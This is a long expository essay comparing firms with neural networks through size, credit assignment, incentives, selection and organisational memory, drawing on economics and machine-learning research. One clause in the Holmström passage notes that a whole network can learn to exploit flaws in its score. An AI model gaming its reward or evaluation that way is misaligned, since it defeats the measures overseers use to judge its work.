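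Some of this history fits a model based on delay. Executives settled disputes by taking them to the central committee, and many in IBM already thought this process was slow and produced bad compromises. An earlier machine, the IBM 4300, was only partly compatible with the mainframes and cost more than its rivals, and most customers chose other machines. But the dispute over the PC has no counterpart in Barr and Saraceno's simulation, where all units contribute to one measure of accuracy and none has a business of its own to protect.

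The conglomerates fit no better. In *Were the Acquisitive Conglomerates Inefficient?*, Klein (2001) compared each of 36 conglomerates with a set of independent firms of similar size in the same industries between 1966 and 1974. He measured their value by Tobin's q, roughly a firm's market value divided by the book value of its capital. Adjusted for other influences on value, the conglomerates' q was 0.36 higher than that of the matching firms in 1966–68, about the same in 1969–71 and 0.17 lower in 1972–74.

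If complexity alone had reduced their profits, the conglomerates should have done badly from the start. Klein suggests that they gained at first by moving money between divisions when some businesses found it hard to raise money elsewhere, and that this advantage later shrank.

Evidence from individual factories is more favourable to Barr and Saraceno. Schoar (2002), in *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, found that firms became less productive overall as they diversified. The plants they acquired improved, but the plants they already owned got worse, as one might expect if managers' attention had moved elsewhere. Yet Schoar also found that conglomerates were more productive than stand-alone firms at any given time. These findings are also hard to interpret because firms choose whether to diversify. A review, *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, reports that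 firms that diversify may have had different opportunities to begin with, which can explain why investors value conglomerates less highly.

Neither case provides much evidence about learning. To support the model, a historian would have to show that a firm's judgements got worse because it had too many or too few people for the complexity of what it faced. Falling profits would not be enough to show this, because they could have many other causes.

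### A firm as a single unit

Barr and Saraceno treated a firm as a whole network. *On the Equivalence of Neural and Production Networks* (Gernhardt and Persson, 2021) treats each producer as one unit in a network that covers an entire economy, with prices as the signals between units.

Their argument begins with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a producer who maximises profit, the logarithm of output then becomes a weighted sum of the logarithms of input prices, plus a constant. Gernhardt and Persson also assume that the price of the product is 1/(1 + output), so that it falls as output rises. The result is

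log(output price) = a(w₁ log p₁ + … + w_n log p_n + z),

where p₁ to p_n are the input prices, w₁ to w_n are weights that depend on the production function, z is a constant and a(x) = −ln(1 + eˣ). This has the same form as the calculation in a unit of a neural network.

With Cobb-Douglas producers, all the weights are negative, because a producer always makes less when its inputs become more expensive. A network of such producers therefore cannot represent every possible pattern. Gernhardt and Persson show that this restriction disappears if some producers can switch between two products, making more of one when an input for the other becomes more expensive.

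To test whether such an economy could learn, Gernhardt and Persson simulated an imaginary country, Islandia, which imports steel and brass and exports clockwork chess players. It has 33 producers, arranged in four layers of eight plus a final manufacturer. After each period, a producer compares the price it received with the price it had expected and slightly adjusts its production method to reduce the error. Nobody tries to improve the economy as a whole. They wanted to know whether Islandia would still learn to produce more when the imports of steel and brass signalled high demand.

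The simulations covered six patterns of demand, with 20 economies for each pattern and 600 rounds of training. Average accuracy rose on all six. On one pattern it rose from 28% to 79%, and on another from 76% to 90%. On the two most intricate patterns it reached only 54% and 55%, barely better than random guessing. On the hardest, which required Islandia to produce more when materials were scarce, accuracy rose from 20% to 32%, which is still worse than random guessing.

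Gernhardt and Persson deliberately made learning difficult in their simulation. The producers remember almost nothing, and price changes take several periods to pass through the layers. Each producer also responds only to its own pricing error, whereas ordinary neural network training adjusts each unit according to how much it contributed to the network's final error. The simulation shows that prices alone can carry enough information for some learning, but not that any actual economy learns this way.

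The same kind of equation can therefore describe an employee in a firm or a firm in an economy, so we cannot use it to determine where a firm ends and the market begins. If Islandia's 33 producers merged into one company, became departments and went on charging one another the same prices for parts, every number in the simulation would stay the same. But the new company would have a manager who could order a department to ignore the prices.

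Fioretti's model includes such a manager. Its departments pay one another in an internal currency for useful information, and those that earn more can bid for more. The manager can take money from rich departments and give it to poor ones, so that the poor ones can adopt solutions that the rich ones found. It can do this only rarely, because frequent intervention would destroy the rewards. For Fioretti, this power to override the payments distinguishes relationships inside a firm from those in a market. This agrees with Simon's view of employment as the acceptance of authority.

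The problem of boundaries also affects the earlier results on size. Van Zandt and Radner concede that they define a firm by a decision that someone has to make centrally, and that they leave out coordination between firms through markets. Their best size for a firm is therefore closer to the best size for a centralised decision, and a company can remain very large by making fewer decisions at its centre.

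### What happens as each grows

Barr and Saraceno's account of estimation error reflects the classical view that a network with too many weights will fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new cases. Later research has shown that this does not always hold.

If a curve with very few adjustable numbers is fitted to ten slightly inaccurate measurements, it misses the pattern. A curve with ten adjustable numbers has just enough to pass through every point, so it may swing wildly between them to accommodate small errors. With a thousand, many different curves pass through all ten points, and the fitting procedure may settle on a smooth one. As the curve becomes more flexible, the error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak near where a perfect fit first becomes possible, then falls again. Researchers call this *double descent*.

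*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the second fall in these terms, but warns that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent also occurs outside neural networks, in linear models and in random forests, which combine many simple decision trees. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that the situation is more complex for deep networks than for the simple models, where mathematicians can characterise the curve rigorously.

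Large language models generally do not show the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that common training practices, such as stopping before the fit is perfect, may prevent it. The models' loss tends to fall smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power, and the formulas that describe this are called *scaling laws*. In an early version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights. Doubling N then lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss by increasing N alone would require a model some 9,000 times larger.

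A later version, the Chinchilla law, brings us back to Barr and Saraceno's two errors. It has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, a model with too few weights cannot represent all the patterns in language. The second term measures that shortfall and resembles approximation error. The third measures the cost of limited data and resembles estimation error, but N does not appear in it. Making the model larger while keeping the data the same therefore never increases the predicted loss.

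When the computing power for training is fixed, there is again a best size. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so a larger model has to be trained on less data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the standard example. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed Gopher, with 280 billion, although both used the same amount of computing power. Gopher was trained on only a quarter as much data. Barr and Saraceno's firms also had a fixed amount of experience, 250 steps. Probably the most useful parallel between their hump and present-day networks is that the best size depends on how much the system can learn from before it has to perform.

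*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable. This is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about corporations from networks with 20 hidden units. The general trend has continued, however. The loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, has kept falling over the years at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

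Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt examined more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. A firm can still raise its total profit by hiring someone who adds less than the average, as long as that person adds more than they cost. Networks also have steeply diminishing returns, since each further 5% reduction in loss requires doubling the number of weights. However, loss measures the quality of a network's answers, while profit per employee measures how much each person earns for the firm.

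Firms and neural networks differ more clearly in the kind of work that growth improves. People who debate whether corporations are already a form of superhuman intelligence point out that firms are far better than individuals at work they can split up. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as the ones Boeing designs. Adding people helps much less on work that depends on one line of thought. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but the rest of the staff would have added little. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team drawn from the public, who voted on each move over the internet.

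Growth does little to speed up a firm's thinking either. A thousand employees can read a thousand reports in the time one employee takes to read one, but each still reads at the same speed, and combining their conclusions takes more time. Radner and Van Zandt analysed this delay.

Engineers who enlarge a neural network add units to a single calculation and train them together, so the whole network can improve at a task that nobody knows how to divide. When a firm hires another employee, it adds a complete mind with its own training and a limited ability to explain what it knows. Employers can improve individual judgement by hiring better people or giving them better tools, but they can't merge two good chess players into one better player.

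## How does each find out which part caused an error?

Engineers can train all the parts of a network together because they can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Computer scientists call the general problem of finding which parts caused a result *credit assignment*. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) defines it as giving credit or blame to the parts of a system according to their contribution to its output. Firms face the same problem. When profit falls, someone has to decide whether the product, the price, the sales staff or the economy was responsible.

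### Backpropagation, step by step

Consider a network with one input and two weights, one after the other:

output = w₂ × w₁ × x.

Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The first layer passes on 2, and the second multiplies it by 3, so the output is 6. The target is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½(6 − 5)² = 0.5. Backpropagation starts from this loss and works backwards:

1. A tiny rise in the output raises the loss by 6 − 5 = 1 times as much.
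2. A tiny rise in w₂ raises the output by 2 times as much, because the first layer passed on 2. The gradient for w₂ is therefore 1 × 2 = 2.
3. A tiny rise in the first layer's result raises the output by 3 times as much, so the signal that goes back to the first layer is 1 × 3 = 3.
4. A tiny rise in w₁ raises the first layer's result by x = 1 times as much. The gradient for w₁ is therefore 3 × 1 = 3.

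The optimiser moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ falls from 2 to 1.97 and w₂ from 3 to 2.98. The new output is about 5.87, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

We can check the gradient for w₁ by raising that weight alone to 2.01. The output becomes 6.03 and the loss rises by about 0.03, which is the gradient, 3, times the change in the weight, 0.01. Engineers could find every gradient this way, but they would have to run the network again for each weight, and large models have billions of weights. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward pass.

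Each weight gets its own exact gradient, but the gradients do not divide the error among the weights. Lowering either w₁ to 1.67 or w₂ to 2.5 would remove the whole error, but doing both would give an output of 4.17, which is too low. The optimiser therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradients after each one.

A weight's gradient also depends on the weights that come after it. If w₂ were 0, changing w₁ would not affect the output, so w₁ would receive no correction however wrong the output was. In a ten-layer network, the first layer receives about a thousandth of the signal if each layer halves it on the way back, and about a thousand times the signal if each layer doubles it. Ororbia lists such vanishing and exploding gradients among backpropagation's long-standing problems. He also notes that there is little or no evidence that brains learn by backpropagation, so a firm could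 lack it and still resemble a brain.

### The manager who passes feedback back

Thinc's programming tutorial *Backpropagation 101* gives the most detailed version of the comparison with firms. It describes a project manager in a vast company who has a team of three. The manager gives each incoming task to one of them and sends the result up the hierarchy. Feedback arrives later, possibly out of order and labelled only with a task number, so the manager keeps a record of who did each task and can send the feedback to the right person.

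Team members also give feedback on the material they receive. Suppose Alex learns that the proposal was not ambitious enough because the client wanted something bold. Alex corrects the proposal and tells the team that supplied the brief that its description of the client was ambiguous. Swapping the two messages would mislead both Alex and that team. In the worked example, the second layer likewise uses a gradient of 2 to correct its own weight and sends back a different signal, 3.

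Thinc's team can learn things that none of its members knows. Two workers, Dani and Ely, each estimate a project's cost, and the manager submits the higher estimate. Only the worker whose estimate was submitted receives feedback. California projects cost $5 million and renewable energy projects cost $8 million, but a renewable energy project in California costs only $10 million because of subsidies. After enough corrections, Dani's estimates are right for ordinary California projects and Ely's are right for anything involving renewables, even if nobody on the team knows about the subsidies. A team that averages its workers' estimates keeps wrongly estimating $12 million for renewable energy projects in California.

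Real firms have channels that resemble this. A performance review tells an employee what to change, a bonus encourages more of the same, and a budget cut reduces a department's influence, much as lowering a weight reduces a unit's influence. Managers can also use their understanding of the business. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the problem across many fields, points out that a company can usually break low profit down into causes such as weak sales or high production costs. It can then trace weak sales to poor quality, and poor quality to a particular part of the production line. It can also disregard a bad result caused by the economy.

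### What the manager cannot calculate

Thinc's manager receives a number that specifies how the output should change, and Alex can work out how the inputs should have differed. To do the same for one employee, a firm would have to know what its profit would have been if that employee had acted slightly differently and everyone else had reacted. Every step in a network is a formula that engineers can differentiate to calculate how a small change in its input alters its output, but nobody has such a formula for a customer's reaction to a phone call.

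Without a way to trace an error to the part that caused it, firms tend to judge people by their immediate tasks. In *Local Responsibility*, a section of Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, a salesman called Charles wins orders that the firm cannot fulfil because his manager, Bill, failed to check the stock. Bill would reward Charles for doing as he was told under a local scheme, but not under a global one, because the sales did the firm no good. Backpropagation avoids this choice by giving each weight its own signal, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the final result, given the values of all the other weights.

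In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland made an early attempt to pass credit along a chain without such calculations. He began to design programs made up of many small rules. A rule that produced a good result received a reward and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, parasitic rules could exploit this system by activating useful rules and collecting rewards without contributing anything themselves.

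People also change their behaviour when they know how others will use the information. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016) described his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters sent him to collect data from its factories for a planning model with thousands of variables, and the factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. After some months he recommended abandoning the model, partly because he suspected staff were gaming the data and partly because even honest data would have been poor. Individual weights in a neural network have no interests that could distort their gradients, although a whole network can learn to exploit flaws in its score.

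Holmström's theory also explains why a firm may choose to weaken its error signals. Suppose a worker receives a fixed wage plus a share α of their measured output. In his model, the best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the measurement, and c″ is how quickly further effort becomes more costly. If r, σ and c″ all equal 1, the best share is a half. If σ doubles, it falls to a fifth. The signal is also the worker's income, so a noisy signal imposes a risk for which the firm has to compensate them. Noise slows a network's training too, but no weight needs compensation for it.

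Firms can remove some of the noise by comparing people. If one salesperson's figures fall by 10% and so do everyone else's in the region, the firm learns little about that salesperson from the fall. Holmström showed that an extra measurement is worth using in a pay contract only if it adds information about what the worker did. But when a firm ranks colleagues against each other, they may stop cooperating or may collude. Most employees receive fixed pay, and firms guide them through job assignments and rules instead. Thinc's team is unusual because its bonuses follow every correction.

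### When nobody knows who shirked

It may be impossible to tell from a team's results how much each member contributed. Suppose ten people on such a team share its profit equally. Each could earn the team another $1,000 by working harder, but would need to receive at least $200 to make up for the time and fatigue. Their share of the $1,000 is only $100, so if they all follow their own interests, none of them will work harder, even though each would receive $1,000 if all ten did.

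A better rule for dividing the money would not help. If one person shirks, the team earns $1,000 less and nobody knows who was responsible. To deter all ten, the rule would have to cut each person's pay by at least $200, or $2,000 in total. But as long as the members share everything the team earns, their combined pay falls by only $1,000.

If the effort cost just $50, equal shares would be enough in this example. Holmström (1982) proved a more general result in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004) sets it out step by step in *Moral hazard in teams*. When people can vary their effort continuously, the most efficient amount is where a little more would cost the worker as much as it earned the team. No rule that always shares out the whole output can then sustain efficient effort, even in a team of two.

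Holmström's remedy was to let an outsider keep some of the money. If full effort by everyone produces $10,000, an owner could pay each worker $300 when output reaches that level and nothing when it falls short. A worker who shirked would save $200 but lose the $300 payment. Earlier economists had argued that firms exist so that someone can monitor team members. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that, in Holmström's account, outside shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody.

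The remedy is fragile. A worker who expects a colleague to shirk has no reason to work, since the bonus will be lost anyway. The owner also gains if one person shirks, keeping $9,000 instead of the $7,000 left when everyone works. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the scheme does not generally work when the workers dislike risk.

When the bonus works, it removes the need to identify who shirked, because everyone already knows what they ought to do. It would not help a firm whose staff were all working hard on the wrong product. That firm would need to learn which decisions were mistaken, and even honest staff might not know.

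### Learning from a single score

In the worked example, the training program had the right answer, 5. Firms seldom have a right answer to compare their actions with; they act and later see a result. In this respect they are closer to networks trained by reinforcement learning, which try something and receive a score for how it turned out.

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on learning in firms, animals and machines, explains the method with an example from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. A network plays 100 games of Pong, making 200 decisions in each to move its paddle up or down. If it wins 12 games and loses 88, the training program labels all 2,400 decisions in the wins as good and all 17,600 in the losses as bad. The program therefore mislabels any good decision in a lost game. But good decisions occur more often in games the network wins, so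 the errors tend to cancel out over many games. Karpathy's network became slightly better than the computer opponent after roughly 200,000 games.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, explains that GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, gives the same credit to every token in an answer. The model answers one question several times, and GRPO compares each score with the average. If one answer in four is correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. This allows for the question's difficulty, much as Holmström's comparison of salespeople allows for the state of the market.

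Giving every step equal credit becomes less informative as tasks get longer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition. In one set of software tasks, AI agents took about 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one fatal mistake on its third turn, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty. A chief executive's bonus tied to the share price has the same defect, since it rewards good decisions, bad decisions and luck alike.

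Reinforcement learning is a better match for a firm than learning from known answers, but only for part of the process. The training program has to find out which actions led to the score, and it may have as little information about this as a board of directors has. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight affected each action, and changes the weights so that the network takes the good actions more often. A board that approves of last year's decisions has no comparable way to adjust its employees' habits and judgement.

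In an experiment Gwern cites, researchers skipped this second step. They trained networks to play Atari games by making thousands of slightly altered copies and combining them according to their scores, without working out which alterations had helped. Methods that used backpropagation needed between a third and a tenth as many games, and their advantage was greater on harder problems.

Networks can also practise far more often than corporations. Over 200,000 games of Pong, a program's mistakes about which moves to blame cancel out, but a firm that enters a new market does so only once. *The UFAI among us*, a forum essay that treats corporations as a kind of AI, also says that corporations are poor at adding up small correlations in the evaluations of their staff. The Pong program learns mostly by adding up correlations of this kind.

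Records alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract case, which we can illustrate with a shop. The manager cuts prices in exactly the weeks when a rival does, but doesn't record the rival's prices. The shop meets its profit target every week. Perhaps the cuts saved the shop, and cutting prices in the other weeks would have done no harm. Or perhaps the shop didn't need the cuts, and cutting prices in the other weeks would have been ruinous. The shop's records would be the same in both cases.

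The solution in Zhang's survey is to return to the same situation, try a different action, and compare the results under the same conditions. Engineers can do this with a network in a simulated game, but it is harder when an agent has already changed something in the outside world. A firm cannot rerun last year. A retailer with many shops can get a good estimate of the average effect of a price cut by cutting prices only in some shops chosen at random, but it cannot test a merger this way.

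Both systems can also judge an action before the final result arrives. Some reinforcement learning systems train a "critic", which predicts the eventual score from the current situation. If the prediction rises after an action, the action was probably good. Firms' forecasts can serve the same purpose. *From T mazes to Labyrinths*, by Levinthal and co-authors, models organisations whose early actions bring no payoff but prepare the way for later ones. Their members gradually learn the value of each preparatory action. *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment* describes a similar process, in which organisations learn to recognise the stepping stones to a goal, and reports that this process reproduces known patterns in learning curves. The likeness is closer here than with backpropagation, because organisations and reinforcement learning systems with critics both use a learned prediction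 in place of a result they don't yet have.

*Revisiting Conway's Law*, an essay by the founder of a start-up called Conway, argues that a company's purpose is to learn about its environment and that AI now makes it affordable to trace results back to decisions. Conway sells a system for doing this, but the essay gives no results from it. A reader objected that staff try to please whoever evaluates them. The founder suggested assigning credit to actions instead of people, but conceded that who was responsible for an action would probably remain a political question.

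### Selection among firms and among networks

Gwern's main argument is about what happens when learning inside a firm goes wrong. If a firm's only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, it gets one bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions, and can learn almost nothing from it. Across many firms, however, good decisions will tend to be more common among the survivors.

A firm learns at two levels. Its managers learn quickly from internal measures such as the number of daily users, but these may be misleading. Bankruptcy tests from outside whether the firm can pay its way, but it works slowly, so a firm may follow a misleading measure for years before it has to make a profit.

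DeepMind used a similar arrangement to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from points it earned during matches, such as those for taking a flag. An agent could collect many points and still lose, so after each set of matches the training program replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often. Selection also changed how much each type of point was worth to an agent, so this slower process corrected the signals that guided the agents' faster learning.

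Firms and neural networks differ in what happens after selection. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and Gwern argues that firms have only the first two. An engineer can copy a successful network exactly, but when a large firm creates a new division or spins one off, the new business may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. Bankruptcy can therefore remove bad firms without replacing them with improved versions of good ones. As evidence, Gwern points to the large differences in efficiency that persist between firms. If firms could replicate reliably, copies of the best should have taken over.

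Firms can still copy one another's practices, even if they can't copy whole companies. One commenter on *The UFAI among us* suggested that a present-day corporation sent back to the 1950s would soon beat its rivals using only the technology of the time. Gwern thinks that, new technology aside, the average firm is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago. Neither offers measurements to settle the question.

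Selection also happens within firms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) cites a study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed pay to paying workers per piece. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the incentive's effect on the average worker, and the other half from more productive people choosing to work there. A firm can thus improve through a change in who works there, even if no individual worker learns anything.

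### When the learners are firms

Under selection, each firm is a separate competitor, but firms also learn in response to one another. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Smooth Markets*. Their "firms" are machine-learning programs, each of which keeps adjusting its behaviour to increase what the paper calls its profit.

Learners that behave well alone can behave badly together. Suppose two firms each control one number, w₁ and w₂, and their profits are

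π₁ = w₁w₂ − 0.05w₁² and π₂ = w₁w₂ − 0.05w₂².

If either number stayed fixed, the other firm would settle on a single best value. But if both start at 1, each firm gains by raising its number, which gives the other a reason to raise its own, so both numbers grow without limit. If the second firm's profit is instead −w₁w₂ − 0.05w₂², whatever one firm receives from the exchange, the other pays, and the two numbers spiral in to zero.

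Balduzzi and colleagues call a system of this second kind a smooth market. Each firm's profit comes partly from its own behaviour alone and partly from exchanges with other firms, in which one side's revenue is the other's cost. The researchers proved that if every firm's profit function is strictly concave, roughly meaning that it curves down from a single peak, the firms will reach an equilibrium however fast or slowly each one learns. The proof assumes that firms adjust continuously, and learning in separate steps is harder to analyse.

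Unlike a single network in training, the market has no common loss to guide it. The firms reach an equilibrium, but the market as a whole doesn't maximise anything. It also doesn't need central credit assignment, because every effect that one firm has on another appears in their accounts.

The team of ten is not a smooth market, because when one worker makes the extra effort, the other nine receive $900 between them and pay nothing for it. They could pay that worker, but they would first have to know who had made the effort.

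## Where does each keep what it knows, and how does it forget?

The firms in that model store everything they learn in the numbers they adjust, but real firms store it in many places. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, writes that most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members, and much of the rest is in documents and databases. A network's knowledge is mainly in its weights, though a language model can also use the text in its context window and files stored elsewhere. These stores differ in how they lose information and in what survives when someone replaces part of the system.

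### The memory of a firm

In *Organizational Memory*, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) listed five places where an organisation stores what it has learned. In a hotel, for example, individual employees remember which regular guest dislikes the ground floor. The hotel's culture includes shared ways of seeing a problem, such as whether a late arrival is a nuisance or a chance to impress. The procedures for turning a booking into a clean room preserve what earlier staff learned about the best order of work. The division into reception and housekeeping determines who should know what. The building also stores information, since a receptionist can tell from a rack of keys which rooms are empty. Walsh and Ungson added external archives, such as the memories of former employees, but gave no separate place to a firm's own databases.

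Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had already made routines central to their theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). A routine is a repeated pattern of coordinated work that can outlast the people who perform it, such as the steps by which a bank clears a cheque. Nelson and Winter argued that firms remember largely by doing, so a routine that nobody performs is at risk of being forgotten. They also argued that an employee's knowledge is effective only in its usual setting, which includes files and message boards, the state of the equipment and what the other employees know.

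In their account, a routine is also a truce. People who once fought over who should do a job, and how, have settled on an arrangement, and changing it may restart the fight.

*Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* (Cohen, Burkhart et al., 1996) records a 1995 meeting where Winter and six other researchers tried to clarify what economists meant by "routine". They observed that some of a firm's knowledge is stored in objects. When a firm replaces a tool or raw material with a supposedly equivalent one, a routine may change unexpectedly, because the old object had also been guiding people's actions. Staff who resist switching to a slightly cheaper supplier may therefore have a good reason, even if they can't fully explain it.

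The same discussion compared routines with neural networks. A routine can be distributed the way a trained network spreads a concept over many units, since there may be no document that describes all of it and no participant who could. But each participant understands part of the job and can explain some of that part to a newcomer, while a single weight has no meaning apart from the others.

Nobody in a firm can learn everything their colleagues know, so people also remember whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory in the 1980s. If one partner in a couple keeps track of the bills and the other of birthdays, each can draw on what the other remembers. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble radios and later tested them in groups of three. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups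 whose members had trained separately.

When someone leaves such a group, some knowledge goes with them, and the others may not know who can now answer their questions. *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines* simulates downsizing, using separate memories for skills, for facts and for which colleague knows what. Hauke, Achter and Meyer (2020) rebuilt the simulation and ran further experiments on it. Because the programmer decides how simulated employees remember, testing whether routines depend on a particular kind of memory requires experiments on people.

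### A routine in the laboratory

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, ran such an experiment with pairs of players and a card game called Target the Two. Wollersheim and Heimeriks, in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, explain the rules. The game uses six cards, the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, which the other can't see. The other four cards lie on the table, two face down and two face up, with one of the face-up cards in a position called the target. The players take turns either swapping their card with one on the table or passing. A hand ends when the two of hearts reaches the target. The players earn money as a pair, and they earn more by using less time and fewer moves.

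The two players have different restrictions. The Colorkeeper may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same suit, and the Numberkeeper only if they have the same number. Suppose the three of clubs is in the target and the other open card is the two of clubs. The Colorkeeper holds the two of hearts, which is the card they need, but can't swap it for a club. The Numberkeeper holds the four of clubs. They can finish in four moves:

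1. The Colorkeeper swaps the two of hearts for the open two of clubs.
2. The Numberkeeper picks up the two of hearts and leaves the four of clubs in its place.
3. The Colorkeeper puts the two of clubs in the target, which is allowed because the card there is also a club.
4. The Numberkeeper swaps the two of hearts for the two of clubs, which is allowed because the numbers match.

The first move gives away the card the pair needs, so it makes sense only if the Colorkeeper expects the second move. With practice, pairs learn to rely on such expectations. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, notes that experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew their partner was about to make.

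Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs of routine: reliability, speed, repeated sequences of actions, and occasional use of a sequence when a better one was available. The pairs developed patterns with the main features of organisational routines. Without warning, the experimenters also made the players exchange roles and put the two of clubs in the target instead. A practised pair might then apply an old sequence where it no longer suited the cards.

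Cohen and Bacdayan attributed these results to procedural memory, which stores how to do things, such as ride a bicycle. Declarative memory stores facts and events. Procedural memory works fast, needs little attention and fades slowly, but people find it hard to put into words. It can also prompt the wrong action in situations that only look familiar. Cohen illustrates this with a story from the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet soldiers landing in Havana wore civilian clothes to avoid detection, as ordered, but then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

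Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who each played the same 40 deals. There were too many possible sequences to memorise. Egidi concluded that each player learned a small set of personal rules of the form "if the cards look like this, or my partner does that, then do this". The full routine came from the two players' rules working together, which is good evidence that people can carry out a coordinated routine without any of them knowing all of it.

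To study change, Wollersheim and Heimeriks had 84 pairs play up to 40 hands of the game, take a ten-minute break and then play with new roles and a new target. They sorted the pairs by their earnings after the change and merged them into groups of four for a longer version of the game. Groups formed from the more adaptable pairs chose more appropriate sequences, but they also acted with more deliberation. Procedural memory can explain how a routine runs, but changing the routine seems to need some conscious thought as well.

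The players in these experiments had one task, and Wollersheim and Heimeriks urged their players not to talk during the game. A firm has manuals, managers and people who leave, and the game has none of these. The experiments show how two people can share a routine, but applying that result to a company of thousands requires further argument.

A network's weights resemble procedural memory in some ways. They produce answers quickly, nobody can learn how to do the task by reading them, and an input that resembles a familiar one can trigger the wrong response. But a language model's weights also store facts, which people keep in declarative memory. Networks in training also lack one of procedural memory's main properties, its slow decay.

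### Weights, context and files

A language model keeps long-term knowledge in its weights and temporary information in its context window. Suppose a user pastes a contract into a conversation. The model can answer detailed questions about it because the text is in the context window. In a new conversation without the contract, the model can no longer answer them, because reading the contract did not change its weights.

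The two stores also differ in precision. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer's internal numbers almost always determine the exact prompt, but the weights hold only traces of most training text. Files and databases, the third store, keep their contents exactly but don't affect an answer until software copies the relevant part into the context window.

Facts in the weights are spread out. A very small network can show how. Let it have two inputs and two weights:

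output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, and 0 when they are 1 and −1. Setting both weights to 1 gives both correct outputs, but neither weight stores either answer by itself. Raising w₁ to 1.5 makes both outputs wrong, changing them to 2.5 and 0.5.

To change the second answer to 4 without affecting the first, an engineer would have to change both weights, setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1. In a large network, each weight affects a huge number of answers, so it is much harder to find a combination of changes that alters only one.

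Some large models divide their weights into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This is the nearest thing in a network to transactive memory. But the router's weights are fixed after training, whereas employees find out through conversation that a colleague has learned something new.

### How much the weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's weights can store by training models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict the ones in its training data better than chance only if it has stored something about them. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down each string with and without the model's help, and counted the difference as memory. As they added more strings, the total memory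 rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Computers typically use 16 or 32 bits to store each weight. Going from 16 to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits stored no extra information.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about one bit for every 520 tokens, far too little to store the text. The estimate is rough because the models in their main table of capacities had fewer than 7 million weights.

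Models trained on real text instead of random strings memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they memorised less about each passage and learned more general patterns. Double descent, the rise and second fall in error described earlier, also appeared at this point. A model with spare capacity can do well on its training data by memorising it, but it can't do this once the data exceed its capacity.

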